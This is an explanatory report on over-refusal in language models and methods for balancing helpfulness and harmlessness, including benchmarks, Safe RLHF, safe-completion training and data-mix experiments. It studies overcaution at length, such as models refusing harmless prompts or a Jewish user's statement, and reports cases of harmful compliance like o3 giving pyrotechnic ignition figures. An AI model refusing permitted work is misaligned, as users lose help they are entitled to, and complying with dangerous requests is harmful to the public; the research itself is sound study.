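Bai and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to how they collected their data. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on red-teaming prompts, and a model only has to recognise such prompts to give it. The data also contained few sophisticated replies to harmful requests, such as ones in which the assistant explains the harm and tries to talk the user out of it, because workers always picked the worse answer and continued the conversation from there. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RL partly fixed the problem. Bai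 and colleagues advised other developers to have workers choose the best answer instead.

### How one word comes to trigger refusals

Refusals spread to harmless requests when a superficial feature of a prompt predicts refusal in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 training prompts contain the word "kill" and the example answers refuse 190 of them. A model that refused whenever it saw the word would be right 95% of the time, and reading the rest of the prompt could correct only the other ten cases. Now suppose the developer adds 180 harmless prompts containing "kill", each with a proper answer. The example answers now refuse 190 of 380 prompts, exactly half, so the word alone no longer predicts whether to refuse. The model has to use other evidence, such as what the user wants to kill.

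| Training data | Prompts with "kill" | Refused | Share refused | Lowest average loss using the word alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 190 | 95% | 0.20 |
| With harmless prompts added | 380 | 190 | 50% | 0.69 |

The last column is the average of −log(probability given to the correct choice between refusing and answering) for a model that uses only the presence of the word. A model that correctly distinguished the prompts to refuse from those to answer could bring this loss close to zero, so the column also shows how much using the context can reduce the loss. The added prompts more than triple this value.

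Balancing one word across refused and answered prompts may not prevent over-refusal. If the model refuses only 5% of all its training prompts, a word that appears with refusal half the time still strongly predicts refusal. And if all 180 added prompts are about computer processes, the model can learn an exception for computing and still refuse questions about killing weeds.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this kind of mistake with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. The prompts fall into ten types of 25 each, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, historical events and private details of fictional characters. The researchers also made small edits to these prompts to create 200 unsafe counterparts, for example by changing killing a Python process (a running program) to killing a person. Without the unsafe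 prompts, a model that answers everything would look good. The researchers read all the responses themselves and separated full refusals from partial ones, where the model objects but also answers.

| Model tested in 2023 | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 0% |
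| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Mistral's two rows look like a trade-off, since the safety instructions prevented most of the harmful answers but caused some needless refusals. Llama 2's rows look different. Removing its original system prompt cut full refusals of safe prompts by 24 percentage points, and the model still answered none of the unsafe prompts in full, although partial refusals of them rose from one to five. Most of the extra refusals of safe prompts caused by the system prompt therefore added no safety that this test could detect.

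Röttger and colleagues attribute the needless refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to certain words instead of the meaning of the whole prompt. Some of Llama 2's partial refusals fit this explanation well. When asked about killing time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities and then listed ways to pass the time, so it could recover the right meaning. However, Röttger and colleagues inferred this explanation from behaviour. Meta has not released Llama 2's training data, so they could not check how often words like "killing" appeared there in harmless sentences.

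Names of social groups, like violent verbs, can trigger refusals of harmless prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people in ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory.

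### What the 2026 audit found

Al Hasan and Biswas say they audited 21 models, but their full table lists 22. Besides XSTest, they used OR-Bench, a 2024 benchmark built around harmless prompts that resemble unsafe instructions. They measured over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts to which it gives an unsafe answer. A second language model classified each response. The table in this report shows eight of the models.

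| Model | OR-Bench: over-refusal | OR-Bench: harmful compliance | XSTest: over-refusal | XSTest: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38% | 0.00% | 9.78% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.22% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67% | 0.46% | 3.78% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.44% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.00% | 12.44% |
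| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% | 0.00% | 2.00% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.56% | 8.67% |

Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B are about the same size, but on OR-Bench the Llama model refused harmless prompts 14 times as often, and its rate of harmful compliance was no lower. Llama-3.1-8B refused a third as many harmless prompts as Llama-3-8B, and its small rise in harmful compliance is within the margin of error. On XSTest, Qwen-2.5-72B refused no harmless prompts and complied with no harmful ones. Models can therefore do well on both measures, at least on these prompts.

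The audit's main result is that the two rates are almost uncorrelated across models (r = −0.032), and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting how it handles harmful requests. The OR-Bench rates in their full table give nearly the same correlation, but it becomes about −0.38 without one outlier, Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. That suggests that models that refuse more may comply with harmful requests modestly less, although with 21 models this could still be chance. Either way, a correlation between models is weak evidence about trade-offs, because better training can improve both rates and hide a trade-off within each model.

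Airavata also shows the danger of relying on a single benchmark. It refused 41% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench but under 2% on XSTest. XSTest is also small, so Llama-3-8B's refusal rate of 4.22% has a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points either way, which is larger than the gap between its rate and Llama-3.1-8B's.

The measurements of harmful compliance are less reliable than those of over-refusal. When Al Hasan and Biswas repeated the classification with a different judge model, the two judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, one judge put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. One of the researchers then read 50 cases described as disagreements between the judges, and reported agreeing with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. Those counts add up to 88, but they could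 total at most 50 if the judges had disagreed on every case, so this check doesn't settle which judge to trust.

The audit covers no proprietary systems and none of the latest open-weight models. Its rates show what training has achieved on two sets of prompts, but they aren't estimates for the newest assistants.

### Safe RLHF

The first of three remedies, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), had workers judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately for the same answers. For a question about becoming a serial killer, a detailed answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness, and the data records both judgements. Workers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm.

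The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, R(x, y). The harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, C(x, y), which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Its loss contains the usual Bradley–Terry term for pairs and, for each answer, the extra term

−log σ( s · C(x, y) ),

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The extra term pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, so that zero marks the boundary.

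RL then maximises the average reward, J_R, subject to the constraint J_C ≤ 0, where J_C is the average cost plus a margin d that the developer chooses. The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of [ −J_R + λ · J_C ].

Training alternates between the two. The model changes to lower the expression in brackets, and λ changes to raise it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, gives the update for λ as

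ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J_C,

with α as the step size. Take λ = 1 and α = 0.1. If J_C is 2, the model is too harmful, and λ rises to 1.22. If J_C then falls to −1, the model meets the constraint with room to spare, and λ drops to 1.08. COVER, by contrast, can't relax once an objective has recovered.

Dai and colleagues applied the whole procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, collecting new red-teaming prompts before the second and third rounds. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also preferred the final model to the original on helpfulness, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The model improved a great deal on both objectives, but it started out poor on both and probably had plenty of room to improve before reaching the frontier.

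Comparison with fixed weights is a fairer test of λ. Dai and colleagues trained on R − ν · C with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the other's expense. Models trained with the middle values, 1 and 2, did better, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than Safe RLHF.

In theory, a fixed weight can do just as well. With a KL penalty in the objective, the best model under the constraint is also the best model for one fixed weight, the value at which λ settles. The observed advantage may come from how λ changed during training, or the seven fixed weights tried may have missed that value. The multiplier is therefore mainly a way to find a good point on the frontier without a long search, and the result is weak evidence that it moves the frontier outwards.

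Separate labels for helpfulness and safety give the reward models information that is lost in a single overall preference. When Dai and colleagues asked workers for one overall preference on the same responses, agreement between workers was 61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when judged separately. Ordinary RLHF on the single preferences notably improved helpfulness, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

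Safe RLHF constrains the average cost, so nine answers with a cost of −2 can offset one with a cost of 10. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the constraint. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the 2025 paper's method adds a high-confidence guarantee, and a later method called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The main Safe RLHF experiments scored helpfulness on prompts chosen largely for their bearing on safety, and did not count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

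### Safe-completions

OpenAI's method changes the reward a model can get for its response to a risky request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with training a model either to comply or to refuse, using OpenAI's o3, which was trained that way. When asked in neutral terms how to set off a pyrotechnic material electrically from a distance, o3 gave exact figures, but it refused a blunter request for the same information. A model that relies on surface cues can therefore answer a dangerous request as well as refuse a harmless one.

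Safe-completion training starts with SFT on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. RL then gives each response the reward

r = h · s.

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance with it. The helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, can be high for doing the task or for offering useful alternatives. Invented scores for a request that is safe only in general terms show the effect:

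| Response | h | s | Product | Equally weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Detail with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The average rewards the dangerous answer almost as much as the refusal, while the product gives it nothing, like a wrong answer under Liu and colleagues' conditional length reward. A bare refusal also gets very little under the product, so training encourages the model to say something useful. Even with the product, the last row shows that a minor violation can still raise the reward if it makes the answer much more helpful.

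Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and sorted them by apparent intent into benign, malicious, and dual-use (could serve either purpose). Safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on the other two groups about the same. Among safe responses, helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4 rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2.

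Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, gave similar results on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. When they compared pairs of responses, they found the safe-completion model's more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe by automated grading, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

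The exception was malicious prompts about illegal activity, on which the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues say in a footnote that these extra failures are probably less severe, as one would expect if the product can reward minor violations. Otherwise, the new model did at least as well on both objectives with the same architecture and amount of safety training, so it improved on the balance that refusal training had reached. Of the three remedies, this one shows the clearest improvement, though the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests.

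OpenAI used the method in GPT-5, whose reasoning version was safer and more helpful than o3 in the same tests. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method. When asked the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give the figures and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. That reply would help a professional planning a legal display more than a flat refusal would, but less than o3's answer to the neutral wording.

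### Competing rewards within one response

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which should help them interpret ambiguous requests. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this thinking often just approves a decision the model has already made. In the four open models they examined, the reasoning rarely explored a harmful reading of a prompt, and when it did, the final answer tended to become more harmful.

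On harmful prompts, they therefore reward the reasoning for exploring the harmful reading, up to a cap, and the answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they reward the whole response for helpfulness. They hope that a model that has thought through the harmful reading will recognise when a request is harmless and answer it.

Adding the two rewards and applying the sum to the whole response did not work. The model soon learned to give safe answers, after which the reasoning reward dominated training. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and helpfulness on those prompts fell. Kim and Kumar then left out responses whose answers were already fully safe. The reasoning became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers tended to occur together in the starting model, and the easiest way for training to improve the answers was to make both safer. Their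 final version normalises the two rewards separately and, unlike GDPO, never adds them. It applies each reward only to the tokens it concerns.

The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and compliance, compared with 0.892 for a model trained with a single reward for answer safety and 0.910 for one trained with the summed rewards. Safety is the share of harmful prompts on which the model withstood two automated attacks, and compliance is the share of harmless prompts, from XSTest and two other sets, that it didn't refuse. When the two are plotted against each other, SEAR-1.5B is on the outer edge of the models that Kim and Kumar compared, so the method appears to slightly improve the best available trade-off between safety and compliance for models of this size.

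The combined score calls for some caution because it is a quadratic mean, √((S² + C²)/2), which favours lopsided results. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, more than a model that scored 0.70 on both measures. Any response that isn't a refusal counts as compliance, however unhelpful it is. The experiment also involved one small model, made by averaging the weights of four training runs, as were the baselines trained for comparison. Reasoning that explores harmful plans could also be a hazard wherever users can read it.

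### How much of the tension is real

For some requests, no training method can remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose professionals and attackers send the same question about pyrotechnics, and nothing else in the conversation distinguishes them. The model will then give full details to the same share of each group on average, so training can't raise that share for professionals without raising it equally for attackers. Giving only general guidance reduces the conflict when it helps professionals more than attackers, but some legitimate users need the same details that make the answer dangerous. Only more information about who is asking, and why, could allow the model to treat the two groups differently.

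Röttger and colleagues give a related argument for tolerating some over-refusal. If a model always helps with violence in fiction, an attacker can obtain real instructions by calling them part of a novel. Preventing this may require refusing some sincere novelists. Röttger and colleagues also point out that a needless refusal makes a model less useful without obviously causing harm, so a developer might reasonably accept several to prevent one dangerous answer.

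Much of the over-refusal that researchers have measured is instead a mistake of interpretation. A capable reader can tell the clearly safe prompts in XSTest from their unsafe counterparts without knowing anything about the user. Qwen-2.5-72B refused none of the safe prompts, which shows that training can eliminate this mistake on this test.

Crude labels are a likely cause of such mistakes. Anthropic's red-teaming data marked which answer was worse and seldom included a good one. Workers who give a single overall preference must decide for themselves how to weigh harm against help, and they agree less often when they have to do this. When they judge the two qualities separately, the conflict can look much smaller. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset labelled this way, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and whether workers had marked the answer safe.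 This is evidence against the idea that helpfulness and harmlessness are opposites in general, though they may still conflict strongly on particular prompts.

Over-refusal benchmarks can't measure how much of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness is unavoidable. They label every prompt as either safe or unsafe, so a perfect score is possible in principle. But the right response to a dual-use request depends on facts that the prompt leaves out, so a test of the trade-off would have to count both the legitimate users a model turns away and the attackers it helps.

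## Choosing how much data each behaviour gets

When helpfulness and harmlessness have separate datasets, choosing how much of each dataset to use works much like setting the weights in a combined reward.

### Proportions as weights

Suppose that a fraction p_i of the training examples teach behaviour i, and let L_i be the average loss on those examples. If each step draws its examples at random, the expected loss is Σ p_i · L_i, and the expected gradient, which determines how the step changes the model, is

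Σ p_i · ∇L_i.

A weighted sum of the losses, with weights p_i, gives the same expression. Doubling the share of refusals therefore has roughly the same average effect as doubling the weight on the refusal loss. Individual steps vary around that average. If refusals make up 1% of the data, about 28% of batches of 128 examples will contain no refusals.

A combined reward scores every answer on every objective, whereas each example in a training mixture usually teaches one behaviour. A model that refused everything would do well on a set of refusals, so only the other examples in the mixture discourage it from refusing too often.

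The shares also matter less than the formula implies when one model can fit all the data. If a single model minimised every L_i, it would minimise their weighted sum whatever the shares were, and the shares would affect only how quickly training reached that model. Refusing to plan a burglary and answering a question about recipes are compatible, so a large enough model can learn both. The shares then matter mostly for prompts between the two, such as harmless questions that sound dangerous.

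### Why equal shares can have unequal influence

Many training programs average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so longer examples count for more. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 refusals of 40 tokens each and 20,000 general answers of 200 tokens each, the refusals are 4.8% of the examples but only 1.0% of the tokens.

Difficulty matters too, because examples that the model already gets right barely change it. For DPO, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, write the gradient on one pair of answers as

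(q − Y) · ∇s,

where q is the model's current probability of preferring the first answer, Y is 1 if the label prefers it and 0 otherwise, and ∇s is the direction that strengthens that preference. If the label prefers the first answer, a pair with q = 0.30 has a multiplier 14 times as large as a pair with q = 0.95 (0.70 against 0.05). *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) draws the practical conclusion that a pair needs no further training once the model's own preference already matches the reward model's.

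Repeating examples runs into the same limit. Ten copies of a refusal make up ten times as much of the training data as one copy, but the model soon predicts the text almost perfectly, and the copies then stop changing the model. They also add no new prompts.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the influence of safety data can vary when its share of the training data stays fixed. They fine-tuned chat models on seven ordinary tasks, including school mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The safety examples came from BeaverTails or from Aegis, another public dataset. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that received an unsafe answer after fine-tuning, averaged over the seven tasks.

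| Safety examples added | Llama3-8B, BeaverTails | Llama3-8B, Aegis | Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTails | Qwen2.5-7B, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24% | 20.24% | 19.06% | 19.06% |
| Random | 59.23% | 7.50% | 50.08% | 13.77% |
| Longest answers | 50.19% | 53.74% | 56.74% | 57.25% |
| Refusals, balanced across types of harm | 27.89% | 6.04% | 22.65% | 5.65% |
| DataRx | 13.70% | 4.31% | 12.29% | 4.64% |

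Training on random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled Llama3's rate of unsafe answers, which Zhang and colleagues blame on noisy samples. BeaverTails includes answers that workers marked unsafe, so the random examples probably taught the model to comply with some harmful requests. Training on the longest answers made the models worse even when the answers came from Aegis. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learn refusal mainly from the first few tokens of an answer, so extra length adds little. That could explain why long answers failed to help, but not why they made the models so much worse. Another possible reason is that long answers are less likely to be refusals.

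DataRx looks for safety examples that supply what the model lacks. It starts with 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers to harmful prompts, and averages the model's internal activations for each group at every layer. Any other prompt and answer then gets a refusal score R, which is its cosine similarity to the refusal average minus its similarity to the compliance average, averaged over the layers. For each candidate, DataRx computes

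R(dataset's answer) − R(model's own answer to the same prompt)

and keeps the examples with the largest gap.

Some of DataRx's advantage over random sampling comes from considering only harmful prompts paired with refusals. The fourth row shows the results of applying that restriction without the ranking. For Llama3 with BeaverTails, the restriction accounts for roughly 31 points of the improvement and the ranking for 14. With Aegis, the ranking adds less than two points.

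A smaller experiment by Zhang and colleagues better isolates the effect of prompt difficulty. They split harmful prompts into those the model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then used the same one-sentence refusal as the training answer for every prompt. All three tested models became safer when trained on the prompts they had answered unsafely than when trained on those they already refused.

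### How much safety data is enough

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early experiment on how much safety data to use. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, then trained Meta's first LLaMA models on the mixture. With no safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the data) were enough to reduce it substantially.

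With 2,000 safety examples, or 9% of the data, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Its scores on general benchmarks barely changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it scored 77.16 with no safety data and 77.09 with 2,000 safety examples. A developer who watched only such benchmarks would have missed the over-refusal.

Bianchi and colleagues also varied how they phrased the safety prompts. Models trained to refuse unsafe questions, such as how to break into a house, obeyed unsafe instructions more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. Their experiment has since led to a rule of thumb, given in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), that if refusals make up about 5% of the training data, the model will respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

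The rule doesn't always hold. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) used the same recipe and measured an attack success rate of 73% with 300 safety examples and still 60% with 1,000. Its own method, which trains the model away from unsafe answers, reached 20% with 1,000 examples. These percentages are consistent with a test of only about 46 prompts, but the gap between the two methods is large. With the paper's own method, over-refusal was minimal early in training and grew as the model became safer, so when training stops matters as well as the amount of data.

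The wording of the training answers matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits the answers in safety datasets into a refusal statement and a rationale for declining. The refusal statements contributed to false refusals, and stock phrasing encouraged models to rely on superficial cues instead of meaning. Training on the rationales alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the models less safe.

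How much safety data appears to harm helpfulness also depends on the test prompts. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) found that more safety data improved safety while helpfulness stayed fairly stable. With all the safety data included, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of prompts in a helpfulness test. It refused far more of a borderline set of harmless prompts that look adversarial, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

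For the next generation of models, Meta added borderline prompts to both the SFT and DPO data to teach the model the difference between unsafe requests and ones that only resemble them (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta also compared data mixes at different model sizes and found that size affects how well a given mix balances violations against false refusals. A proportion that works for one model may therefore be wrong for a larger one from the same family.

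In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), training on refusals of harmful political prompts cut unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests from 26.26% to 0.14%. The same model's false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, so much of the apparent safety may have come from refusing indiscriminately. Adding both harmful and harmless borderline examples cut false refusals of harmless borderline prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%. Proper refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%, a small loss relative to the gain, but one that could matter if the missed prompts are the most dangerous.

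A few well-chosen harmless examples can work better than a large general set. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the cues that lead to refusals from the harmful training data, then builds harmless examples that contain the same cues. In its tests, 248 of these examples gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. General examples seldom contain those cues, and the Alpaca set left strong over-refusal.

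More safety data can make a model less safe. When Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data, random BeaverTails examples made the models worse as the share grew. Small amounts of Aegis helped a great deal, but adding more sometimes raised the rate of unsafe answers again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the few kinds of risk in the selected examples. Neither kind of error reliably falls as the amount of data grows, so a developer would have to measure both at several amounts.

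### Keeping only the examples on which objectives agree

Preference data allows a finer choice, because workers or reward models can judge the same pair of answers on several objectives. In the DPO gradient, ∇s is the same for every objective and only Y differs. One step can therefore bring the model closer to every objective on that pair if all the labels agree, but objectives whose labels disagree have gradients that point in exactly opposite directions.

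Suppose the model prefers the first answer with probability 0.6, while the helpfulness label favours the first answer and the harmlessness label favours the second. The multipliers are −0.4 for the helpfulness label and +0.6 for the harmlessness label. With equal weights, they cancel only when the probability is 0.5, so training on both labels teaches the model to favour neither answer.

Xu, Tong and colleagues proposed a criterion called Reward Consistency, which excludes preference pairs on which the objectives conflict. The developer samples several answers to each prompt and scores every answer on every objective. A pair stays in the training data only if the preferred answer scores at least as well as the rejected one on every objective.

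Few pairs survive strict filtering when there are many objectives. If the objectives were independent and ties never occurred, K of them would agree on a random pair with probability 2^(1−K). That is 50% for two objectives, 6.25% for five and about 0.006% for fifteen. Real objectives overlap, so more pairs survive than this, but the loss can still be large. *STAGE* (2026) used fifteen objectives and sampled 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts. Strict filtering, together with some sampling constraints, left fewer than 2,000 training examples.

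### Choosing which objective to label

Vu and colleagues take the opposite approach to disagreement. Labelling every pair on every objective is expensive, so their method, OGC-DPO (objective-conditioned gradient coverage DPO), chooses which objectives to label for each pair. It spends a fixed budget on the combinations of pair and objective likely to change the model most.

In each round, the model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. For each objective k, a small predictor trained on earlier labels estimates p_k, the probability that a new label will prefer the first answer. OGC-DPO then scores each question as

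|q − p_k| · √(φᵀ V_k⁻¹ φ).

The first factor is large when the model's current preference differs from the expected label. In the second, φ is the normalised direction of the update, and the matrix V_k records the directions already covered for objective k. This factor is large when the update's direction is new for that objective. The method picks 300 questions one at a time and updates the relevant V_k after each choice. It gets the labels from reward models and trains on them with DPO. The first of the six rounds uses random questions because the predictors have no labels to learn from yet.

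Vu and colleagues compared OGC-DPO with random selection and two earlier active-learning methods, giving each method 1,800 labels in total. The gains were clearest on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | Average reward, random | Average reward, OGC-DPO | Weaker objective, random | Weaker objective, OGC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 | 10.72 | 5.43 | 6.74 |
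| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 | 8.71 | 3.79 | 7.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 | 9.66 | 8.54 | 9.13 |

OGC-DPO also had the highest average reward for every model on two datasets with four and five objectives, but often by very little. With five objectives, Gemma scored 67.97 with OGC-DPO and 67.92 with the best alternative. The reported spreads come from repeated evaluation, so they don't show how much results would change if training were repeated.

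The scores for separate objectives are more informative. On the five-objective dataset, the other methods mostly improved Qwen's scores for complexity and verbosity while lowering those for helpfulness or correctness. This fits the claim in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) that training on a single combined signal favours the objectives that are easiest to optimise. OGC-DPO raised both helpfulness and correctness.

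### Whether to drop the conflicts

OGC-DPO has no special rule for conflicting pairs but tends to select them. If one predictor gives a label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the model's probability must differ from at least one of them by 0.4 or more. Conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of its selections on PKU-SafeRLHF and 58–80% on the five-objective dataset. When Vu and colleagues excluded these pairs and used the same budget for other pairs, average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that filters such as Reward Consistency can discard useful training signal.

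That result doesn't refute Reward Consistency. Vu and colleagues excluded conflicting pairs from a small pool, so the model often had less to learn from the replacements. A developer with plenty of data might find better ones. Vu and colleagues also report only the average over objectives, which doesn't show whether filtering protected any single objective. The same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results.

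The training algorithm may also matter. Vu and colleagues used a method from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* to combine the objectives' gradients. That paper argues that a plain weighted loss can miss updates that would improve every objective. Conflicting pairs could be useful with that method but cause interference with a weighted loss.

Vu and colleagues give examples of informative and uninformative conflicts. In the informative pair, the user asks how to make a phishing website more sophisticated. Both answers refuse, but the first offers guidance on collecting data lawfully and the second warns about the law. The first scores 16.87 points higher on helpfulness and 6.19 lower on harmlessness. Reward Consistency would drop this pair, although the first answer refuses the harmful request and still offers something useful. In the uninformative pair, two refusals with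 the same ending differ by 0.25 points on helpfulness and 2.69 on harmlessness.

OGC-DPO's score may not separate these cases. Under the formula that Vu and colleagues use to generate labels, a refusal that scores 2.69 points higher has a 94% chance of being preferred. If the predictor has learned this probability and the model favours neither response, the first factor of the score is 0.44, close to the 0.5 that a label with no uncertainty would give. Only the second factor could then exclude the pair. A threshold on the size of the disagreement would separate these two examples, but neither method has one.

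Selecting for disagreement also picks up labelling errors. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* describes a pair in which the reward model favoured a wrong answer while the language model being trained favoured the correct one. A method that selects for disagreement would prioritise such a pair, and training on it would make the model worse.

Even a correctly labelled conflict may not teach good judgement. In another informative pair, the user asks for a senator's home address. Giving an address scores 10.09 points higher on helpfulness and 45.38 points lower on harmlessness. Both gaps become near-certain labels that record only which answer scored higher, so the much larger loss in harmlessness counts for no more than the gain in helpfulness. Training on both labels with equal weights pulls the model towards indifference between refusing and giving the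 address. A developer who wants the model to learn from this case has to decide which objective takes priority.

A prompt can stay in the training data after a conflicting pair is dropped, if other answers to it form a pair that doesn't conflict. When a user asked how to manipulate people psychologically, one of the trained models declined and suggested ways to communicate better. That answer scored 6.97 on helpfulness and 17.88 on harmlessness, while a bare refusal from another model scored −6.28 and 16.62. Because the first answer scores higher on both objectives, Reward Consistency would keep this pair, and the model could still train on a hard prompt. Finding such pairs requires at least one good answer among the samples, which is least likely on the prompts where the model most needs to improve.

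## How two behaviours interfere inside the model

Two objectives can still interfere after contradictory examples are filtered out, because the remaining examples change the same weights. Training a model to answer physics questions, for instance, can alter how it solves equations. Researchers usually explain such side effects by comparing the directions in which two objectives push the weights.

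### Gradient conflict

The gradient of a loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. If g_A and g_B are the gradients of the losses on behaviours A and B, a step of size α on B changes the loss on A by about

−α · (g_A · g_B),

where g_A · g_B multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. *Recon* (2023), a paper on training one network for several tasks, uses this formula to define when one task harms another. The loss on A rises when the product is negative. Dividing the product by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them:

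cos(g_A, g_B) = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖).

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two gradients conflict when their cosine is negative.

The standard account goes back to *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which looked at conflict between gradients together with two other conditions: a large difference in the gradients' sizes, and high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the weights move. Conflict probably became the popular explanation because it follows directly from calculus, is easy to measure and suggests a remedy, which is to remove the conflicting part of each gradient before the update.

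Measurements have not strongly supported the idea that conflicting gradients predict performance. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) reports that the number of gradient pairs with a negative cosine, counted during each pass through the training data, did not correlate well with how the networks performed. This fits what Lu and Jiang found in language models.

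Training on behaviour B can harm behaviour A far more than expected from a near-zero cosine between their gradients. If the gradients have the same length and their cosine is −0.02, a step on B should undo only 2% of what an equal step on A achieves, so three hundred steps on B would cancel about six steps on A.

### Four subjects in turn

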